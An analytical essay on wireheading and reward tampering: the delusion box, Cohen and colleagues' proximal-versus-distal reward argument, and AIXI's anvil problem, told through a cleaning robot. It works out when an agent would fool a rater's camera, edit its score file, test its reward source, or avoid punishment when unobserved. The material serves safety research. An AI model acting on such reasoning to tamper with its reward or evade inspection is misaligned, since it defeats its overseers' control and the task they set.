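- If it never tries the box, it expects 100 × 0.5 = 50.
- If it tries at once and the box exists, it receives 100. If the box doesn't exist, it receives 0 for one step and then 99 × 0.5 = 49.5. With P short for P(DB), the expected total is 100P + 49.5(1 − P), or 49.5 + 50.5P.

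Trying beats never trying when 49.5 + 50.5P > 50, which means P > 0.5/50.5, or about 1%. Waiting one step to try is worth 49.5 + 50P, which is less than the 49.5 + 50.5P from trying at once. So a robot that is 98% sure there is no box should still try immediately.

With *n* steps, the same reasoning gives the condition P(DB) > *r̄* / (*n*(1 − *r̄*) + *r̄*). If the work brings a reward of 0.5 per step, the agent tries the box when P(DB) exceeds about 9% over a horizon of 10 steps, or about 0.1% over 1,000 steps. The table compares this condition with Ring and Orseau's bound and with an intermediate case in which a failed attempt ends all further reward, perhaps because someone switches the robot off.

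| Average reward from work, *r̄* | Ring and Orseau's bound | If failure ends all reward | If failure costs one step in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

An agent's doubt about a link is therefore poor protection when a failed attempt uses up few steps and the horizon is long. Suppose an agent gives the link only a 5% probability of working and can earn 0.5 per step from work. It would try the link if failure used up one step in 100, but not if failure used up all of them, so Ring and Orseau's bound alone is not enough to show that such an agent is safe.

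### Agents that seek something other than reward

Ring and Orseau consider three more agents with access to the delusion box. All four agents plan with the same equations and can have the same beliefs about the environment. They differ only in their utility and horizon functions.

| Agent | Utility | Steps that count | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward | All up to a fixed distance ahead | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
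| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the percepts meet the goal, otherwise 0 | All, with the weight halving at each step | Yes, to show itself the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted its latest percept correctly, otherwise 0 | All up to a fixed distance ahead | Yes, to make its percepts predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(*h*), which is higher for less probable histories | Only one step, a fixed distance ahead | Not consistently |

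In a 2013 note, Hibbard wrote that for the reward-seeking agent, the delusion box is precisely analogous to the rat's wire. The other agents have no reward signal, so he regarded the box in their case as a natural extension of wireheading.

The goal-seeking agent uses the box because its goal is defined by its percepts. Suppose the goal is for the robot's sensors to show a spotless floor, and a goal reached in *n* steps is worth 2⁻ⁿ. Cleaning takes five steps, so it is worth 2⁻⁵. Programming the relay to send a picture of a spotless floor takes one step, so it is worth at least P(DB) × 2⁻¹. The robot uses the box once P(DB) exceeds 2⁻⁵/2⁻¹ = 1/16, or about 6%. In general, the threshold is 2⁻ᵏ, where *k* is the number of steps the box saves on the shortest route to the goal. If the box saves no steps, the threshold is 1 and the argument gives no reason to use it.

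The argument for the prediction-seeking agent depends on how quickly it can learn. In the theory, the agent's best predictor discards at least half of the remaining environments (by weight) after each wrong prediction, so it needs about −log₂ ρ(*q*) errors to identify an environment with prior weight ρ(*q*). The environments that contain a box have more total weight than the true environment alone, so the agent needs fewer errors to become convinced that there is a box than to identify the true environment. With invented weights of 2⁻¹⁰ for all the box environments together and 2⁻²⁰⁰ for the true one, it needs about 10 errors instead of about 200. Once more than half of the remaining weight is on environments with a box, the agent programs the box to send it a predictable sequence and stops making errors, though it may still know very little about the office.

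The boxes have different side effects for different agents. The reward-seeking agent can replace the reward and keep the rest of the percept, so it still sees the world accurately. Ring and Orseau compared its behaviour to human drug use, but noted that the agent does not lose its ability to reason or take in information. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite what they see, so they blind themselves. Ring and Orseau thought this made them more like humans than the reward-seeking agent.

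The knowledge-seeking agent gets more utility the less probable its history is, so it looks for percepts that rule out many environments. Suppose it starts with eight equally likely environments, four of which contain a delusion box. Using the box can rule out the four without one, but after that the box only returns what the agent has programmed, so the remaining probability stays at 4/8. If the agent looks at the inner environment instead, each yes-or-no observation might halve the remaining probability, until only the true environment is left, at 1/8. So the agent has a reason to stop using the box, although it may well try it first.

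This result depends on a condition that Hibbard (2014) gave in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, that the agent's programs for the box cannot produce random percepts. If they can, the agent can make its history as improbable as it likes without learning anything about the office. The same weakness appears without a box. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), a survey, classes an agent with this utility as a "Square" knowledge-seeking agent, and *AIXIjs* (2017) reports that such agents fail in general in environments with randomness. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), the closely related entropy-seeking agent gets distracted by noise when it should be telling environments apart. A later type of knowledge-seeking agent avoids this problem. Its utility is how much a percept reduces its uncertainty about the environment, so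 random output from a relay would give it no utility.

The knowledge-seeking agent can know as much about the box as the reward-seeking agent does, but it leaves the box alone because it has a different goal.

### What the agent has to believe

The reward-seeking agent's calculation, including the single attempt, uses five beliefs.

| Belief | Where the calculation uses it | What the belief concerns |
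|---|---|---|
| The environment contains a box, with probability P(DB) | Both bounds | The environment |
| If there is a box, *a*₃ brings a reward of 1 | Value of using the box | The effect of an action on the percept |
| If there is a box and the robot only works, it gets *r̄* on average | Value of leaving it alone | The floor, the rater and the score file |
| If there is no box, rewards lie between 0 and 1 | Both bounds | The range of possible rewards |
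| A failed attempt costs one step of reward | The single attempt | The environment |

None of these beliefs concerns the agent's code, memory, processor or learning rule. Like AIXI, the agent also needs no separate locating knowledge.

Two parts of the calculation might still look like self-knowledge. The first is the maximum in the second value equation, which assumes that the agent will keep choosing the best action at later steps. When the robot plans to use the relay 100 times, its plan depends on 99 choices it has not yet made. The agent makes this assumption without representing whatever will produce those choices, much as a person can plan to take the bus every day next week without a theory of the brain. The assumption is also part of the formula, not a hypothesis the agent could find evidence against.

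The other candidate is the utility function. To judge that a reward of 1 is better than 0.5, the agent has to apply its utility function to imagined percepts. But it can do this without having beliefs about the function, just as a pocket calculator adds without representing how it adds. Evaluating the formula requires computing *u*, but never predicting that a machine somewhere computes *u*.

We can test whether self-knowledge matters by giving the robot false beliefs about itself. Suppose it believes that its decisions come from a computer in another city, when they come from the processor in its casing. As long as it predicts the same percepts after each action, all five beliefs keep their values and it still chooses *a*₃. A belief about its hardware would matter only if it changed the predicted rewards. For example, a robot that expected the relay to burn out its processor and end its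 rewards would predict less reward from using it. A robot without this belief would not predict that loss and would be more likely to use the relay.

Greater self-knowledge doesn't make the agent avoid the box either. Ring and Orseau note in a footnote that a Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, would not prevent the agent from using the box. A Gödel machine rewrites its own program when it proves that the new program will get more utility. If its utility is the reward it receives, a program that uses the box gets more utility.

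### Arguments that are not yet proofs

Ring and Orseau called their results "statements" and supported them with "arguments" because they did not claim the rigour of theorems and proofs. Hibbard noted in 2012 that the arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". The reward-seeking agent's inequality is complete once P(DB) and *r̄* are given, but the argument does not establish whether a learning agent ever reaches the required probability.

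The argument has a larger gap for the knowledge-seeking agent. Ring and Orseau argued only that an *optimal* knowledge-seeking agent, which already knows the true environment, would not consistently use the box. They extended this claim to the learning version because they expected each learning agent to end up behaving like its fully informed counterpart. The definitions also contain a small error. Utilities are supposed to lie between 0 and 1, but this agent's utility, −ρ(*h*), is never positive. Adding 1 to every value fixes this without changing the agent's choices.

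These gaps only slightly weaken the claim about self-knowledge. To show that a self-model is unnecessary, we need only one agent without a self-model for which using the link is the best choice, and the inequality provides one. The unproved steps concern how agents learn about their environments, so a full proof would need more detail about their priors and exploration, but it would not need to give them beliefs about their own code. The gaps would do much more to weaken a claim that every reward-seeking agent ends up using a box.

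Hibbard pointed out that the arguments work for any prior ρ, not just AIXI's. He found that they also hold for an agent that keeps only the most probable model of its environment, instead of a mixture of all models as AIXI does. A single model is closer to what a real robot could learn.

### Agents that never try the box

Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent had already explored enough to make P(DB) as high as their argument required. An earlier paper they cited for this style of proof gives a reason to doubt that assumption. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, Orseau proved that AIXI can be suboptimal in a certain sense, and extended the result to any fixed prior. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) explains that the key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

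An agent that stops exploring too soon may never find the box. In the example with 100 steps, a robot that gives the box a probability of 0.5% expects a total reward of 49.75 if it tries the box and 50 if it never does, so it sweeps. If sweeping produces no evidence about the relay, its estimate stays at 0.5% and it makes the same choice next time. It would try the box only if something else raised its estimate enough, such as a reward that changed when an engineer serviced the relay.

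A bad prior can keep an agent away from the box even if its work earns little reward. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow almost any fixed rule. In the robot's case, the rule could be "sweep, and send nothing to the relay". The prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the robot follows the rule, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the robot breaks it.

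The construction has a parameter ε. With ε = 0.05, the robot gives the punishing environment a probability of 1/1.05, or about 95%, and the normal mixture of environments about 5%. Breaking the rule brings a reward of at most 1 per step in the normal case and nothing in the other, so its value is at most about 0.048. The robot would therefore break the rule only if it came to expect 0.05 or less per step from following it. As long as it obeys, the two hypotheses predict the same percepts, so the probabilities it gives them don't change. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still cites this prior as a case in which AIXI does not converge to optimal behaviour.

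A robot like this leaves its reward channel alone because of a false belief about the world. It would be just as unwilling to try the relay if it had a perfect model of its own processor, and a robot with a better prior would try the relay even if it knew nothing about its processor. The exploration limit therefore matters for predicting whether an agent will interfere, because an agent may never find a link it could use. It doesn't support the view that a lack of self-knowledge protects the reward.

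Designers who want better learners would also tend to remove this obstacle. Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration can reduce the harm from bad priors. Lattimore and Hutter built an agent similar to AIXI but with added exploration. They proved that it is weakly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments for some ways of discounting future reward, including the common geometric one. This means that the average gap between its value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero.

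A theorem of Lattimore and Hutter has a consequence for delusion boxes, though they don't discuss them. Suppose a deterministic environment has a box that always works and a finite list of programs for it. The best achievable value is always 1, because the agent can set its reward to 1 at every step. If the inner environment's reward is always below, say, 0.9, an agent whose average shortfall shrinks to zero must use the box at almost every step in the long run. This proves what Ring and Orseau needed an assumption about exploration to conclude, though for a different agent from AIXI. Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no computable agent can be weakly asymptotically optimal over the theorem's whole class of environments. Their agent is therefore uncomputable and, like AIXI, is not in its own hypothesis class.

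### A link built to be easy

Ring and Orseau build the box into the environment. It works from the first step and runs any program the agent sends, and the agent can use it without penalty. It also stays hidden from the inner environment, so no rater gets suspicious. In this part of the paper, nothing can damage the agent or change its code. Ring and Orseau acknowledge that these agents are immortal and have nothing to lose by using the box, and they drop this assumption later in the paper. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that the general framework also leaves out the possibility of the agent dying or being incapacitated.

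*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a list of research problems, recommended experiments with more realistic versions of the box. It noted that a box is easy to attach to any reinforcement-learning environment, but that environments in which one arises naturally would be more valuable. Experiments with an attached box can show what an agent does with such a link, but not how often real surroundings contain one or how hard it would be to find.

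The robot needs to be more confident before trying a less reliable link. Suppose it has a photograph that fools the rater in only 60% of the minutes it hangs over the lens, so a working link brings an average reward of 0.6 per step. If the robot has 100 steps, earns 0.5 per step from work and loses one step on failure, it should try the link only if the probability that it works is at least about 5%, compared with 1% for a perfect box. If the photograph fools the rater in half the minutes or fewer, trying it never brings more reward than working. How well the photograph works depends on the tape and the rater, and the robot can learn about both without learning anything about itself.

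The box's construction matters more to the claim about self-knowledge, because it gives the agent ready-made actions that operate the box. With a natural link, the agent has to find such an action itself, and the knowledge it needs depends on the link. Covering a lens takes knowledge of lenses and tape, while rewriting an estimate in its own memory without a lever takes knowledge of its own computation. Ring and Orseau's calculation applies to either link once the robot can predict that an action will raise its reward. The calculation gives no reason to think that a robot ignorant of its own program could find the action that rewrites the estimate.

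## Checking that the agent can learn where its reward comes from

Ring and Orseau's calculation starts from P(DB), the probability the agent assigns to a delusion box, without showing how the agent would arrive at it. A robot that has only ever swept has little evidence for estimating this probability, because the steps of its reward chain have always agreed with one another. Its experience gives it no reason to think the lens or the file is worth changing.

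Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would consider several hypotheses about what its reward depends on, and would have a reason to test them.

### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

Their example begins with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1. The number measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, and is always right. A camera films the display, a program reads the number off the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Nobody could build such a box, but assuming one rules out the usual explanation for bad behaviour, that the designers rewarded the wrong thing. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen adds that the agent must learn for itself how its actions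 change the number, because nobody has a program for the real world to give it.

Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen so far:

- The distal hypothesis: the reward equals the number on the box.
- The proximal hypothesis: the reward equals the number that the camera picks up.

Cohen uses "proximal" because the camera is closer to the agent's computation. The terms come from the problem of distal content, a philosophical puzzle about why a perception is of a distant object and not of the signal that reaches the eye. Another proximal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number travelling down the wire after the program reads the picture.

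More data of the same kind cannot separate the two. Bayes' rule gives the odds after some rewards have arrived:

$$\frac{P(\text{prox} \mid \text{rewards})}{P(\text{dist} \mid \text{rewards})} = \frac{P(\text{prox})}{P(\text{dist})} \times \frac{P(\text{rewards} \mid \text{prox})}{P(\text{rewards} \mid \text{dist})}$$

If the box showed 0.4 and the reward was 0.4, both hypotheses predicted it, so the last fraction is 1. It is still 1 after ten thousand such rewards, so an agent that started with odds of 1 to 8 against the proximal hypothesis still has those odds.

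The agent can tell the two hypotheses apart with a sheet of paper. Suppose the box shows 0.4, and the agent writes 0.9 on the paper and holds it between the box and the camera. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal one predicts 0.9. The agent receives 0.9, so the distal hypothesis is false. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter's article for general readers in The Conversation, describes the next step, in which the agent concentrates on maximising the number its camera picks up.

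The test was almost certain to end this way, because the reward does pass through the camera. Suppose the box also sent its number to the agent by radio, and the agent's reward came from the radio signal. The paper would then leave the reward at 0.4, and the camera hypothesis would fail. But a hypothesis about the radio signal would fit, and the agent could interfere with the signal instead. Cohen and colleagues state the general result in terms of a message and its referent, the thing the message is about. People send a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this, because all its evidence about what people want arrives as further messages.

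### The same test in the office

The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives a version closer to the cleaning robot, in which an agent glues a printed photograph of a smiling person onto a camera that detects smiles. The article uses "world-model" for any account of how actions cause rewards. The robot has at least four world-models to choose from. The table shows the reward that each predicts for one minute and the reward the robot would actually receive.

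| What happens in that minute | Reward follows the floor | Reward follows the picture | Reward follows the button | Reward follows the file | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean floor, no interference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dirty floor, no interference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dirty floor, photograph over the lens | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dirty floor, robot presses the button | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
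| Dirty floor, robot writes a 1 into the file at the last moment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All the robot's ordinary experience is in the top two rows, where the four hypotheses agree. The photograph rules out the floor as the source of its reward, pressing the button rules out the picture, and writing to the file rules out the button.

The robot can stop after the photograph. It will not know whether its reward follows the picture, the button or the file, but under all three theories a photograph brings a reward of 1. If it concludes that its reward follows the picture, it will be slightly wrong, but its predictions will be correct as long as the rater is there.

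The robot loses little reward if it runs the photograph test at the start of a shift, when the floor is dirty and the reward would be 0 anyway. The test only delays sweeping by a minute. With the magic box, the agent can run the test without giving up any reward, and the only effort is holding up the paper. If the number on the paper is higher than the one on the box, the agent expects its usual reward under the distal hypothesis and a higher one under the proximal hypothesis.

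### The six assumptions

Cohen and colleagues' argument rests on six assumptions, so they do not claim that every agent would run this test. Cohen goes through the assumptions in the Hear This Idea interview. The table lists them and shows what each one concerns.

| Assumption | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| 1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about how its unfamiliar environment works, at least as well as a person would. | The environment, which is what the hypotheses are about |
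| 2. It weighs the costs and benefits of finding something out, and probably acts rationally on the result. | The agent's planning |
| 3. It probably does not start with a strong bias against the proximal hypothesis. | The agent itself, meaning the prior it starts with |
| 4. An experiment that separates the two hypotheses costs little, whichever of them is true. | The environment, which determines the possible experiments, and the agent's planning horizon |
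| 5. If no theoretical argument could rule out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it. | The environment, and what actions can bring about in it |
| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at a game, if winning is possible. | The agent's planning, compared with that of its opponents |

The first four assumptions lead to the experiment. Assumptions 5 and 6 support the further conclusion that the agent would secure its reward channel against people who might interfere.

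Only assumption 3 concerns the agent itself, and it describes the agent's prior, meaning the beliefs it starts with. Someone judging the agent needs to know about this prior, but the agent can have it without knowing, just as a person can be suspicious of strangers without noticing it. None of the six assumptions requires the agent to have beliefs about its own code, memory or hardware.

### Modelling the origin of reward

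Cohen later explained that Assumption 1 means the agent *will* form good hypotheses about how its environment works, not only that it could if it tried. That includes how the environment produces rewards, so the assumption entails that the agent deliberately models the origin of its reward. Cohen regretted that his wording had not made this clear.

Requiring an agent to deliberately model the origin of its reward makes the assumption more demanding, but the agent doesn't need to be self-aware to do this. The origin is a place in the world, such as a floor, a lens or a file, and the agent models it by predicting how the reward would change if that place changed. It has to compare several candidate places, which don't include its own program, and use the comparison to choose its actions. Critics reply that trained agents may not seek reward at all, but that is a separate question from what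 they can learn.

Cohen's argument for the assumption shows how ordinary this kind of modelling can be. He imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the first few plays of each game to find out what brings success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that touching one of three objects scores a point and the agent can touch one object per play. If it tries them in turn until one scores, it misses once on average and scores about 49 points. If it picks an object at random and sticks to it, it averages about 17. The better player has a model of where points come from, which it could have without knowing that it runs on a computer.

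The agent does not need a separate module for forming hypotheses. Cohen says designers could build this behaviour in explicitly, or find it by searching many possible policies for those that do well. If they found it by search, an outsider might see the agent test its reward source without being able to identify the part of the program that holds the hypotheses.

### Could a strong bias keep the proximal hypothesis out?

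Cohen acknowledges that Assumption 3 fails for some agents, such as one that has only ever played chess. The distal hypothesis is that reward comes from winning at chess. The proximal hypothesis has to describe a planet, a computer on it that simulates chess games, and the signal by which the computer records a win. This makes it much longer than the distal hypothesis, though both predict the same rewards.

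AIXI weights hypotheses by program length, so if the longer story took 30 extra bits, which is surely too few, the proximal hypothesis would start out about a billion times less likely than the distal one. Cohen gives an example with the same ratio, in which testing is pointless for an agent that cares only about its next five rewards. The earlier condition for a single attempt also implies this. If work brings 0.5 per step, an agent with a horizon of five steps should try a link only if the probability that it works is above about 17%. At a billion to one against, trying would be worthwhile only with a horizon of about a billion steps, or some 1,900 years at one step a minute.

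The cleaning robot, by contrast, has to model rooms, objects and perhaps other cameras to do its job, so a hypothesis that includes a lens adds little to what it already represents. If describing the lens takes three extra bits, the odds against the hypothesis are 8 to 1 and its probability is about 11%. Even if the robot already earns 0.9 per step from work, a test over 100 steps is justified at any probability above about 8%, so 11% is enough. Cohen answers the objection similarly, arguing that once an agent's tasks require it to understand computers, cameras and infrastructure, the proximal hypothesis no longer takes much extra information to represent.

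These figures depend on measuring simplicity by program length. A trained neural network has its own biases, which can't be determined by counting bits, so whether assumption 3 holds for a given network is an empirical question. Cohen says the assumption can also hold for an agent in one setting but not in another.

Designers might try to create the bias on purpose. An interviewer suggested showing the agent numbers on sheets of paper during training and signalling that they are not its reward. Cohen replied that the agent could revise the proximal hypothesis to account for the signal. If the designers press a button to cancel a reward, the hypothesis becomes "the reward equals the number the camera picks up, as long as nobody is pressing the button". This version is slightly more complex, and Cohen thought that enough such additions might make the agent ignore the hypothesis altogether.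 He wanted other people to investigate this. However, the agent may find a shorter version that covers every case, such as "the reward is whatever number arrives uncancelled", and extra buttons would then add no complexity.

Cohen also expects a strong bias to make an agent less capable in general, because the agent would become certain of one hypothesis when the evidence fits two. In a game he discusses, an agent gets its reward for reaching a star that has always been at the right-hand edge of the screen. When the star appears on the left, a good agent tries the more plausible goal and changes its behaviour if no reward follows. An agent that was already certain it should go right keeps going right even when it gets no reward.

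That reply is stronger against a general habit of ignoring alternatives than against a bias that applies only to reward channels. The floor and lens hypotheses lead to the same actions in almost all ordinary cleaning, so a robot that never considered the lens might clean as well as any other. But nobody has shown how to give an agent such a narrow bias and keep it in place while the agent learns about cameras for other reasons.

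### Could experiments cost too much?

The objection to assumption 4 is that the agent may gain too little from a test to justify running it. A short horizon has this effect, as it did with the delusion box. Cohen accepts this and recommends short-horizon agents partly for this reason.

The price also rises if somebody is watching. Suppose the robot gives the lens hypothesis a probability of 11%, earns 0.5 per minute from work and has 100 minutes left. If nobody notices the test, its expected total is

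0.11 × 100 + 0.89 × 49.5 ≈ 55.1

compared with 50 for simply working. If an inspector who notices the photograph switches the robot off at once, the expected total falls in proportion to the chance of that. The test then pays only while the chance is below about 9%. An occasional inspection could therefore deter this robot, provided that the robot knows about the inspections and expects to lose its rewards.

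Cohen replies that a brilliant agent can usually come up with an experiment that requires little sacrifice. It is hard to be sure that no such experiment exists when the agent may be better at finding one than its designers. This is a good reason not to assume that experimenting would require too much sacrifice in an office with a camera within reach. The argument is much weaker for the chess agent, which can only move pieces. An interviewer remarked that it was hard to see how such an agent would experiment at all, and Cohen agreed.

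The agent may not have to run the experiment itself, because some accidents would separate the hypotheses in the same way without the agent giving anything up. For example, a poster might fall in front of the lens, or a rater might fall asleep and lean on the button. In a real building, such accidents happen sooner or later, so a judge who has ruled out deliberate experiments should still ask whether the agent keeps learning from what happens around it.

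An agent can also decline a cheap test because of how it plans, which is why Cohen lists assumption 2 separately. He had designed an agent for which it fails. This pessimistic agent keeps several plausible models of the world, judges each course of action by the model in which it turns out worst, and asks a human mentor to act when every option looks bad. In the robot's case, three models might matter:

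| Model | Probability | Total if the robot tapes the lens | Total if it only sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward follows the picture | 0.3 | 100 | 50 |
| Reward follows the floor | 0.6 | 49.5 | 50 |
| Someone switches the robot off for taping | 0.1 | 0 | 50 |

An agent that averages over the models expects a reward of 59.7 from taping the lens, so it tapes it. The pessimistic agent compares the worst cases, 0 for taping and 50 for sweeping, and sweeps. The pessimistic agent's caution about the world is what protects the reward here, since both agents have the same beliefs about the lens and neither has any about its own program.

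### Two cameras

A robot that finds out its reward comes from a camera sometimes also has to learn which camera. Suppose two cameras film the office, only one feeds the robot's reward, and the robot gives each a probability of one half of being that one. A picture counts as 1 if it shows a clean floor and 0 otherwise. The link from camera to reward is imperfect, so in 10% of minutes the reward differs from the value of the picture from the camera that feeds it.

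When both pictures are the same, the robot can't learn from the reward which camera the reward depends on. When camera 1 shows a clean floor and camera 2 shows a dirty one, a reward of 1 has a probability of 0.9 if the reward depends on camera 1. If it depends on camera 2, a 1 can only be an error, which has a probability of 0.1. Receiving a 1 therefore multiplies the odds in favour of camera 1 by 0.9/0.1 = 9.

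| Minute | Camera 1 | Camera 2 | Reward | Odds, camera 1 to camera 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 to 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 81 to 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 729 to 1 |

If three disagreements all point to camera 1, the odds that it feeds the reward are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%. A disagreement that wrongly pointed away from camera 1 would have divided the odds by 9. If camera 1 does feed the reward, all three disagreements point to it with probability 0.73, and at least two do with probability 0.97.

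If the pictures differ in one minute out of 50, waiting for three disagreements takes about two and a half hours. A robot can produce the same number in three minutes by hanging a cloth over one lens while the floor is clean.

The robot has gained a little locating knowledge. Telling which of two equally likely cameras matters takes one bit of information, and the robot now has nearly all of it. It has learned that the reward it receives depends on camera 1, but nothing about how it turns rewards into behaviour, where its processor is, or whether it has one.

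To see why this still counts as knowledge about the robot, suppose a wiring plan on the wall states that camera 1 feeds robot A and camera 2 feeds robot B. A robot could memorise the plan and still not know which lens to tape, because the plan doesn't show which robot is reading it. If the test shows the robot that camera 1 feeds it, it can infer from the plan that it is robot A. But it doesn't need that inference to tape camera 1, and a robot that had run the test without ever seeing the plan would tape the same lens. A robot with two photographs can skip the test and cover both cameras.

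The knowledge also gives the robot no reason to edit its own program. When an interviewer asked why an advanced agent would not alter its code, Cohen answered that an agent with the camera hypothesis judges actions by the number its camera picks up, and altering the code does not raise that number. An agent with a hypothesis about a memory cell inside its computer would judge differently, but it would first need some way to form that hypothesis.

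### When the knowledge is hard to get

In the two-camera calculation, the robot would learn more slowly if errors were more frequent. With errors in 40% of minutes, each disagreement multiplies the odds by only 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the robot needs 17 more disagreements for camera 1 than against it to pass 729 to 1. With errors in half of all minutes, it learns nothing about where its reward comes from. Designers cannot make much use of this, because the robot also learns very little about cleaning from a reward that is wrong so often.

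Delaying the reward is more practical. If the robot receives one reward a month, it can collect at most one disagreement a month, and it may have trouble working out which day's picture the reward reflects. Having many candidate cameras also slows the robot down, but less. With 1,024 candidates and no errors, the robot could show a clean floor to half of them, keep the half that matched the reward and repeat, finishing in ten rounds. With errors in 10% of minutes, it would need roughly twice as many rounds even with the best strategy. Designers could also pick one of two cameras at random each minute. The reward would then follow each camera in about half of the disagreements, and the robot would have reason to cover both.

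The robot can't learn about some links from the rewards it observes. If two hypotheses differ only in a part of the machine that the robot's actions never touch and that never fails, both predict the same rewards forever. The estimate of the world in the robot's memory is a likely example. A photograph can change what a camera picks up, but no ordinary arm movement would reveal that estimate as the source of the reward.

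An agent that stops receiving rewards once it starts work, or stops learning from them, cannot test where its reward comes from. Cohen mentions this case in discussing the star game, and expects such agents to be less useful in some settings. The reward channel is still not safe from them, despite their uncertainty. Cohen has argued that a rational agent that takes both hypotheses seriously but can no longer test them would try to satisfy both. In the magic box example, it would put a 1 in front of the camera and also work to raise the number on the box.

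The cleaning robot can do the same if it has time to sweep and tape in one minute. Suppose it assigns 80% probability to the floor hypothesis and 20% to the lens hypothesis. As before, sweeping works with probability 0.9 and the photograph stays up with probability 0.98. Sweeping alone has an expected reward of 0.9. Doing both has an expected reward of 0.9 under the floor hypothesis and 0.998 under the lens hypothesis, because a clean floor still counts if the photograph falls off. The average is about 0.92, which is higher than for sweeping alone, so the robot does both without finding out which hypothesis is true.

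## Checking whether an agent that cannot represent itself is held back

A robot can learn that its reward comes from a lens or a file without learning anything about its own program. A sceptic might accept this but still doubt that such a robot is dangerous. AIXI's hypotheses leave out AIXI itself, so it may badly misjudge what will happen when its hardware breaks, and such an agent might destroy itself before it reaches its reward button. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* thought this flaw was enough protection against dangerously unfriendly AI, because "a suicidally foolish AIXI is only a waste of money".

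Rob Bensinger, who wrote that essay, partly agrees. He expects even a careful Cartesian agent to miss out on an intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself, because it cannot see that better hardware would change its choices. He therefore doubts that Cartesian agents are plausible candidates for a hostile superintelligence. But taping a photograph over a lens takes no self-improvement, so the objection holds only if the confusion also gets in the way of much simpler actions.

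### The anvil

The sceptic's best example is the anvil problem. The wiki entry *Anvil Problem* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI and its computable variant AIXI*tl* would sooner or later let an anvil fall on themselves "just to see what happens". He reasoned that they cannot conceive of any outside event changing the structure of their own computation. The entry's LessWrong edition dates the remark to 15 March 2008.

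A program in AIXI's formula can describe an anvil falling on the grey box under the robot's left panel, and it can output any percepts afterwards. But it cannot describe the fall ending the process that chooses the actions, because that process is the series of maxima in the formula, and no program contains it. The formula keeps taking maxima up to the horizon, whatever happens to the box.

Bensinger lists some things AIXI might expect after the blow. If all its experience comes from a laboratory, it will probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If grit has sometimes clouded its camera, it may expect a clearer view once the lens is out of the way. It might even expect to move heavy objects more easily without a clumsy robot body.

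Suppose the robot earns 0.5 per minute from work and has 100 minutes left. The probabilities below are invented.

| What the robot predicts after the anvil falls on its processor | Total reward | Probability before any warning | Probability after some warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards continue as before | 50 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Rewards rise to 0.8 per minute | 80 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Rewards stop | 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

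Before any warning, dropping the anvil has an expected total of 0.90 × 50 + 0.07 × 80 = 50.6. Leaving it alone is worth 50, so the robot drops it. After the warning, the expected total for dropping it falls to 47.1, and the robot leaves it where it is. The unwarned robot makes a bad bet because it gives too little probability to the outcome that any engineer would expect. Idle curiosity plays no part, despite Yudkowsky's wording, since AIXI's formula counts only reward.

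Bensinger thinks AIXI's preference for short programs makes this mistake hard to avoid. A program that matches the percepts so far and then goes permanently silent when the anvil lands needs extra code for the switch. Some shorter program matches the same percepts and keeps producing more after the anvil lands. If AIXI has never seen its own hardware destroyed, it has no evidence to make up for the extra length. AIXI could therefore come to drop the anvil, but it won't necessarily, because whether the bet looks attractive also depends on what else it has learned about boxes, anvils and robots.

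### The hand near the button

The evidence against the sceptic comes from the same essay, which Bensinger wrote as a dialogue with Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Xia proposes to solve the anvil problem by training. A human would watch AIXI and lower its reward a little when it starts to lift the anvil or approaches the edge of a cliff. AIXI would then keep away from both without any idea of death.

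Bensinger answers that AIXI would see the trainer's hands move towards the punishment button before each punishment, and would correctly suspect that without the hands there would be no punishment. Given the chance, it would go near the cliff edge while nobody was watching and find that nothing bad happened. This is another form of the experiment with the sheet of paper. The hypotheses "the edge brings punishment" and "the hand on the button brings punishment" both fit every supervised trip to the cliff, but only the second fits an unsupervised trip that goes unpunished.

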